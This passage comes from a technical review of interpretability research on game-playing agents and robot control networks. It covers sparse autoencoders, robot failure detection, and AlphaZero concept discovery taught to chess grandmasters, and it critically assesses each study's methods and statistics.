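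The evidence for the slots' names is weaker. The matching gives every part of the observation a slot, even if the connection is faint, and losing a battle doesn't show what the agents did wrong. If the slot for enemy 3 represents that enemy, forcing the slot off should change how the agents treat enemy 3 in particular. Sun and colleagues checked one name over the course of a battle. An agent's slot for enemy 1 weakened as the enemy moved away, recovered when the enemy came near, and dropped sharply when it died.

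### An autoencoder that also predicts the action

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned vectors, leaves the agent unchanged. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one on an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent must put nine objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the agent can't see. The two possible rules both assign buckets by shape, but no shape goes in the same bucket under both. A good player therefore guesses a rule and switches to the other if the game rejects the first move.

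The agent is a transformer that receives the current board and up to eight earlier moves with their results. For each activation $h$, Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert\hat h-h\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert G(z)-\ell\rVert^2$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for reconstruction and sparsity. In the third, a linear function $G$ must use the concept amounts $z$ to predict the scores $\ell$ that the agent gives to its possible actions. This encourages the autoencoder to keep the information that matters for behaviour.

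The researchers then looked for vectors that indicate which shape or bucket the agent chose. They selected those that were correct at least 80% of the time when active. At least one selected vector was active in 79% of the decisions involving a given shape, and in every decision involving a given bucket. But the vectors are wrong on different decisions, so their errors add up across a group. When any vector selected for a bucket was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time.

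The vectors' success with buckets is also less surprising than it looks, because the third term rewards the autoencoder for predicting the action. Tan and colleagues don't compare this autoencoder with one trained without that term.

One vector was active mainly at the start of a game, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected of a guess between two rules. The vector may represent a trial guess, or only the combination of a first move, a circle and bucket 1. Inspection can't show which, and the researchers did not suppress or amplify the vector.

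### Predicting when a robot will fail

OpenVLA is a large neural network that controls a robot arm from a camera image and a written instruction. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran it 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded in 52% of the runs. At each step they averaged the activations of all the image patches at the network's earliest layer. A sparse autoencoder then reconstructed this average from at most 64 of its 2,048 vectors, called features.

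A linear classifier then predicted failure from the average amount of each feature over the last 40 steps. On new runs, it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one 81% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier that used the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore kept most of the information about failure. But the features came from an early layer, which has done little processing, so they may describe the scene more than the robot's decisions.

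A warning is useful only while the robot can still succeed. To find the point of no return, Rogers and colleagues restored saved states of the simulator and let the robot try four more times from each. Before that point, the classifier's score fell to 0.71. At one threshold, it flagged 55% of failures before the point of no return, typically 160 steps ahead, but also raised false alarms in 25% of successful runs. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 14% but flagged only 33% of failures in time.

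The researchers next looked for single features linked to failure. For each feature, they took the 30 runs in which it was most active and counted the successes. Four features had only one success each. For three of them, all 30 runs came from one task, placing two coffee pots on a stove, which the robot failed 88% of the time overall. A feature unrelated to failure would show about 26 failures in 30 runs of that task, so 29 is weak evidence, particularly after a search through 2,048 features. The fourth feature is more convincing because its runs came from four different tasks. It was strongly active when the robot stayed almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move.

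A vision-language model described each feature using clips in which the feature's activity rose sharply. A second model used the description to predict which other clips would activate the feature. Its average score was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when it was given a different feature's description. The quality of the descriptions varied a lot. For one failure feature, its own description scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while a different feature's description scored 0.95. Rogers and colleagues did not alter any of the features, and they describe the features as markers of failure rather than causes.

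### Testing a robot's features by holding them on

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) went further in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* with a method called MIND. They studied the robot policies OpenVLA, $\pi_{0.5}$ and LingBot-VLA. They trained their autoencoders on each token separately, so the activation for an image patch isn't combined with the activation for the coming movement.

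MIND chooses names from a fixed list of facts, which the simulator can check at every step. Some concern the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others concern the next action, such as "gripper closing next". For feature $i$ and fact $c$, let $F_i$ be the set of activations in which the feature is active, and $X_c$ the set in which the fact is true:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F_i\cap X_c|}{|F_i|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F_i\cap X_c|}{|X_c|}$$

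A fact can serve as a feature's name if precision is at least 0.9 and recall at least 0.05, with at least 50 activations. If several facts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The name must then pass the same thresholds on runs that were not used to choose it. When a named feature is active, the fact is therefore true at least 90% of the time, but the feature may be inactive in up to 95% of the cases where the fact is true.

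The researchers applied the same rule to several controls. On OpenVLA, no name passed for the network's individual units, for random directions, for features with shuffled labels, or for the features of an untrained copy. The advantage was smaller in simulated tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, where the autoencoders found names for 42 to 53 facts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single units and 8 to 11 for random directions. On OpenVLA, a second autoencoder with a different random start shared 81 to 83% of the named features, which is encouraging because autoencoders can vary a lot between runs.

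These results contrast with those of an earlier study by Swann and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues report that the earlier study found most features were active only in a few particular runs or scenes, and that fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features were general. They attribute the difference partly to that study averaging all the tokens in a frame. This is plausible, but they did not repeat their own analysis with averaged tokens.

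To test whether features affect the robot, a feature was held at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a run. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while other features and random directions raised it by at most 8 percentage points.

On $\pi_{0.5}$, the features had the opposite effect to what their names suggest. The feature for moving one way was active almost only before such movements, but holding it on reduced their share from 36% to 6%. Classifiers trained with labels gave directions with the same reversed effect, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal. A researcher who had only inspected the feature would have correctly described when it is active but predicted the wrong effect. The names for states, such as "bowl grasped", were not tested this way.

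MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. The table shows the probability that it ranks a failed run above a successful one, compared with a detector that uses the full activations:

| Policy and tasks | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, four simulated tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
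| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The real-robot scores are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

Explaining a failure was much harder than detecting it. A language model receives the record of active features and writes a short diagnosis, such as that the policy chose to close the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. The diagnosis named the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. The researchers suggest that the list of facts may be too coarse to separate the types.

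### What a single step leaves out

OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, so its activations can't show that the gripper has hovered over a pot for 40 steps. A robot that repeatedly starts to lower its arm and stops is in trouble, but each step may look normal. Both robot studies add the missing history outside the network. Rogers and colleagues average over 40 steps, while Ahmed and colleagues track how often each feature has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames and how often it switches on and off. Without this history, MIND's detection scores on two sets of OpenVLA tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.81 and from 0.92 to 0.79.

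The StarCraft and rule-learning agents do have access to their past, so a single activation can distinguish two situations that look the same. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent can choose a different move on the same board after a rejection, and its active features change with the move. But the researchers' names for these concepts still refer to one moment, such as the bucket the agent is choosing or the enemy it is facing.

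A sequence of choices is harder to find by clustering single states. In Pacman, Zahavy and colleagues found that the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left and ending at the top left. This order appears in the transitions between clusters, not within any single cluster. The map would look the same whether the network represents the whole route in advance or only picks the next brick from the agent's current position.

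## Can concepts behind a plan be found and taught to people?

A chess plan unfolds over many moves, and the alternatives a player rejects can be as informative about it as the moves played. Schut and colleagues used both to look for the concepts behind AlphaZero's plans, then tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's best players. They released the study as a preprint before publishing it as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

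### Chosen and rejected lines

AlphaZero's network makes two estimates about a position: how promising each move is, and who will probably win. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero also runs Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a growing tree of moves and replies. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the search rule for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. In position $s$, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

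$$U(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the search's current estimate of the move's value, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there.

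At the end of the search, the tree contains the line of play AlphaZero rates best for both sides, along with many worse ones. Schut and colleagues compare the best line with a rejected line, which has a lower estimated value or fewer visits. They ignore pairs that are nearly equal on both measures, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

Let $z_t^+$ be the activation at some layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The concept vector $v$ is the solution of

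$$\min_v\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ \ge\ v^\top z_t^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

The norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it tends to set most entries to zero, which reflects the researchers' view that a concept should leave out irrelevant detail. The constraints require the chosen line to express the concept at least as strongly as the rejected line at every step. The inequality is reversed for plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

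As written, the problem has a useless solution, $v=0$, which gives every position a score of 0. This satisfies all the constraints with the smallest possible norm. Neither the preprint nor the main text of the article explains how the researchers exclude it. One standard remedy is to add a margin, so that the chosen line must score at least 1 more than the rejected one.

Suppose a layer has two units, and after one move the activation is (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 1) in the rejected one. Only the first unit distinguishes them, so the smallest vector that scores the chosen line at least 1 higher is $v=(0.5,0)$, which gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. After the second move, the activation is (2, 4) in the chosen line and (3, 1) in the rejected one, so the same vector gives the rejected line the higher score. The smallest vector that works for both steps is (0.5, 0.5), with scores of 2 and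 1 after the first move and 3 and 2 after the second.

Requiring a margin at every step can be too strict. In the corridor with the key and the door, an agent that starts in the middle picks up the key only on its second move. After one move, the agent doesn't have the key in either the chosen line or the rejected one, so a vector for "holding the key" can't meet the margin, even though the purpose of the plan is to get the key. Requiring a margin only for the total over all steps would still exclude $v=0$ but allow this concept.

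A single pair of chosen and rejected lines imposes few constraints, and the layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 units, so many unrelated vectors could satisfy those constraints. The researchers therefore add rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later points, up to five steps before its end. This makes a vector less likely to fit by accident or mix several concepts.

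The constraints don't depend on the order of the steps, so shuffling the steps while keeping each pair of activations together would give the same vector. The method can therefore find something that is more present throughout a plan, but it can represent "first provoke a weakness, then exploit it" only if single activations already encode that sequence. They may partly encode it, since networks of this type receive the previous seven boards along with the current one.

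### Checking the method on known concepts

Schut and colleagues tested the method on labeled positions, using concepts visible in a single position, and report that it found good vectors from few examples. They also amplified vectors inside the network to test whether the vectors influence play.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, adapted the method to a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as knight outposts, where pawns support a knight deep in enemy territory. The vectors were 77% to 86% accurate, depending on the concept, compared with 71% to 82% for an ordinary linear classifier. The comparison may favour the vectors, which are trained only to rank a position with the concept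 above one without it. If their accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, they were tested on an easier task than classifying each position separately.

These checks support the method, but they can't show that a vector found without labels is meaningful. Schut and colleagues say that many of their vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so they needed a way to pick out the useful ones.

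### Where to look for new concepts

Before extracting any vectors, the researchers narrowed the search by comparing two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. The stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves, since these should involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

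To choose the layers, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered more directions than human games at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body (8,269 versus 7,857), and at layer 23, which leads to the choice of move (6,771 versus 6,544). In the raw inputs, the counts were nearly equal, with 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games.

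The researchers treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The proxy is very rough, because an extra direction may reflect an unusual arrangement of pieces rather than an idea about how to play. The difference is a reason to search these layers, but it is weak evidence that they contain knowledge people lack.

### Can another network learn the concept?

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. Schut and colleagues collect prototypes for each vector, which here are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scores at least as high on the vector as a rejected line at every step. They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then proceed as follows:

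1. They choose a student from earlier versions of AlphaZero. It is the latest version that agrees with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions.
2. They train the student on the training prototypes to match the final network's move probabilities, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.
3. They measure how often student and teacher now choose the same move in the test positions.

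This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. For the concepts shown in the article, the student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training.

Any lesson from a stronger player might help a student, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students learned less than those trained on prototypes. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit wasn't specific to the concept. The prototypes may simply be better chess lessons. Training a student on the prototypes of one concept and testing it on those of another would help show how much of the benefit is specific to the concept.

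### Is the concept new to people?

The second filter tests novelty. The researchers find the main directions of the activations from human games, $u_i^h$, and from AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$. They then measure how well the first $k$ directions of each set can reproduce the concept vector:

$$\mathrm{novelty}_k(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2$$

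For example, let $v=(0.6,0.8)$, with (1, 0) as the main human direction and (0, 1) as AlphaZero's. With $k=1$, the human direction leaves an error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.28. A concept passes if its score is positive for every $k$ tested. This test removed 27.1% of the vectors that had survived the first filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

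A positive score can be very small, so the filter doesn't require that human games lack the concept. It also compares the games people have played, not what they know, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a complex new concept will usually be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material. They consider it new if it applies such ideas in situations where players wouldn't normally use them.

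### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two players studied the same set. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, which gave a baseline.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved four new puzzles per concept.

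An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept or what the concept was. They report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which appears to include repeats. If so, each player saw 24 to 32 different puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
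|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The article gives the last result as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the article's reported gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's figure of 44%. Together, the players solved 13 puzzles before the teaching phase and 24 after it.

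In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour weakens the protection of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In AlphaZero's main line, four moves after the detour begins, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count, yet ends up with the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

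The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching phase and two of four after it. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the preparatory move "useful" but said the pawn advance "is not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to exploit weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. To clarify this, they built a graph linking the new vectors to known concepts. The graph connected this concept to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links are too broad to explain when a player should use it.

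### What caused the improvement?

The study had only four players, so its results are at best a proof of concept, as the researchers acknowledge. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But performance improved on only eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Given that breakdown and four puzzles per concept, the standard error must be at least 0.3. This puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures. The 13 results also aren't fully independent, because each player contributed several.

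A larger problem is that the study had no control group. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might realise that the natural move is usually wrong and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players already search for unusual ideas, so they are less susceptible. A fairly easy control would have been to test each grandmaster on the concepts that another had studied. If the players improved equally on those, they probably learned something general about AlphaZero's style or the puzzles.

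The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, not the quality of the move. This makes little difference in some positions, such as one example where the researchers say AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps an advantage. In others, a second move may be equally good, but a player who found it would get no credit. Players could also raise their scores by learning to imitate AlphaZero without getting stronger. Checking every answer with a separate chess program would show whether players were finding better moves or only moves more like AlphaZero's.

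*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) used a comparison group to help identify what people learned from machines, though it did not extract concepts from a network. Successive generations of people learned a task from earlier players. In some groups, the first learners could learn from machine players, while other groups contained only people. People in the mixed groups made moves that matched the machine's more often, and the difference remained in the fourth generation. One participant discovered the best strategy independently, so without the human-only groups it would have been hard to tell how much people had learned from the machine.

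People may also learn from strong programs without anyone extracting a concept. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players improved after programs surpassed them. Concept vectors would be worth the extra work only if they helped players learn more than the same number of well-chosen games would.

The grandmaster study measured whether players chose the right moves, so it doesn't show whether they recognised the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a model teaches a learner a concept through examples and quizzes, and the learner then predicts whether the concept is present in new positions. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them.

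### Contrastive autoencoders for Leela

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept. Poupart instead trained one sparse autoencoder on many pairs of good and bad lines from Leela Chess Zero. Each input joins the activation of the starting position to that of a later position in either the chosen line or a rejected one.

The autoencoder divides its features into two groups. Common features $c$ should describe what the two lines share, such as the starting position, and differentiating features $d$ should describe what sets them apart. If + marks the chosen line and − the rejected one, training adds the penalty

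$$\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1+\lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1$$

to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity. The first part is zero when the common features are identical in both lines. The second multiplies the differentiating features entry by entry, so it is zero when no such feature is active in both. For example, $d^+=(3,0)$ and $d^-=(0,1)$ give no penalty, while $d^+=(3,0)$ and $d^-=(1,1)$ give a penalty of 3. Another term trains a linear classifier to tell from the differentiating features which line a position came from.

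The separation mostly failed. On new data, a classifier that used the differentiating features had an F1 score of 0.566, while one that used the common features scored 0.537. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the reported scores show the reverse. Either way, the gap is small, even though the differentiating features were explicitly trained to tell the lines apart.

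The choice of lines may be partly responsible, though Poupart lists its effect as an open question. A rejected line is hard to distinguish from the chosen one if it is almost as good or reaches similar positions. The task is also harder than Schut and colleagues' because they allow a different vector for each plan, while Poupart's classifier has to recognise good lines in general.

Poupart interprets some features, including one that seems to mark safe squares for the king and another that seems to mark threats involving rooks. These examples are hand-picked, and a recognisable feature may not explain why the search preferred a line. There would be stronger evidence that a king-safety feature is part of a plan if suppressing it led the search to choose a line that exposed the king.

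### Do deeper layers lose human concepts?

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's later layers, and a study by Lomasov and colleagues suggests that human concepts may be hard to find in such layers. In the 18-layer transformer they examined, classifiers recognised the six labelled concepts with 70% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 and 5, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy by layer 15. They conclude that the network's representations become more "alien" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

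The fall in accuracy is clear, but it may simply mean that the network discards information about knight outposts once it has used it, since the last layers have to produce a score for a move. A classifier's failure to find a human concept doesn't show that the network represents a non-human one. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small neural network that read the activations of the whole input, not just those at the move. It had more information than the linear classifier but did worse for every concept, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the classifiers are to train, as well as what the chess network represents.

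Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Classifiers trained on standard chess were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these positions, a smaller drop than the 10% to 20% in the paper's summary. The researchers infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the classifiers may have learned patterns specific to standard chess even if the network had not, and 240 positions are too few to train good classifiers for Chess960.

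Results from another chess network also don't fit a general decline. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) took 93 concepts from the chess program Stockfish, such as the space a player controls, and measured how strongly each layer favours moves that increase each one. These preferences were mostly stable in the middle layers, then rose steadily for some concepts and fell for others in the last layers. This method measures how a concept relates to the choice of move, not how easily a classifier can detect it, so both results could be correct.

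In the AlphaZero study, a vector from a late layer that matches no human concept could represent a new strategic idea, or it could be part of the calculation that turns an evaluation into a move. The novelty filter can't distinguish these cases. The teachability filter helps more, but a student network could also benefit from copying the calculation.

### Chess research since the AlphaZero study

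Newer work has produced larger sets of chess features, though mostly for single positions. *Chessformer* (2026) describes 8,192 features from Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves. The researchers extracted them with a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of part of the network rather than its own input. They could trace each feature's activity to particular squares. They call the features highly interpretable, and they displayed the first 20 from each layer rather than choosing the best ones. But because Maia-3 learned from human games, it is less likely to contain ideas that people lack. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) discusses similar methods for Leela's transformers, including one designed for attention, and presents chess as a good setting for studying multi-step reasoning.

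*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 concepts to study how another version of Maia imitates players of different strengths. A program can detect each concept from the current board, which makes comparisons between skill levels precise. According to the paper, this choice excludes planning over several moves. The concepts can describe an attacked square or an exposed king, but not White's need to provoke a pawn move now so that a queen sacrifice works later.
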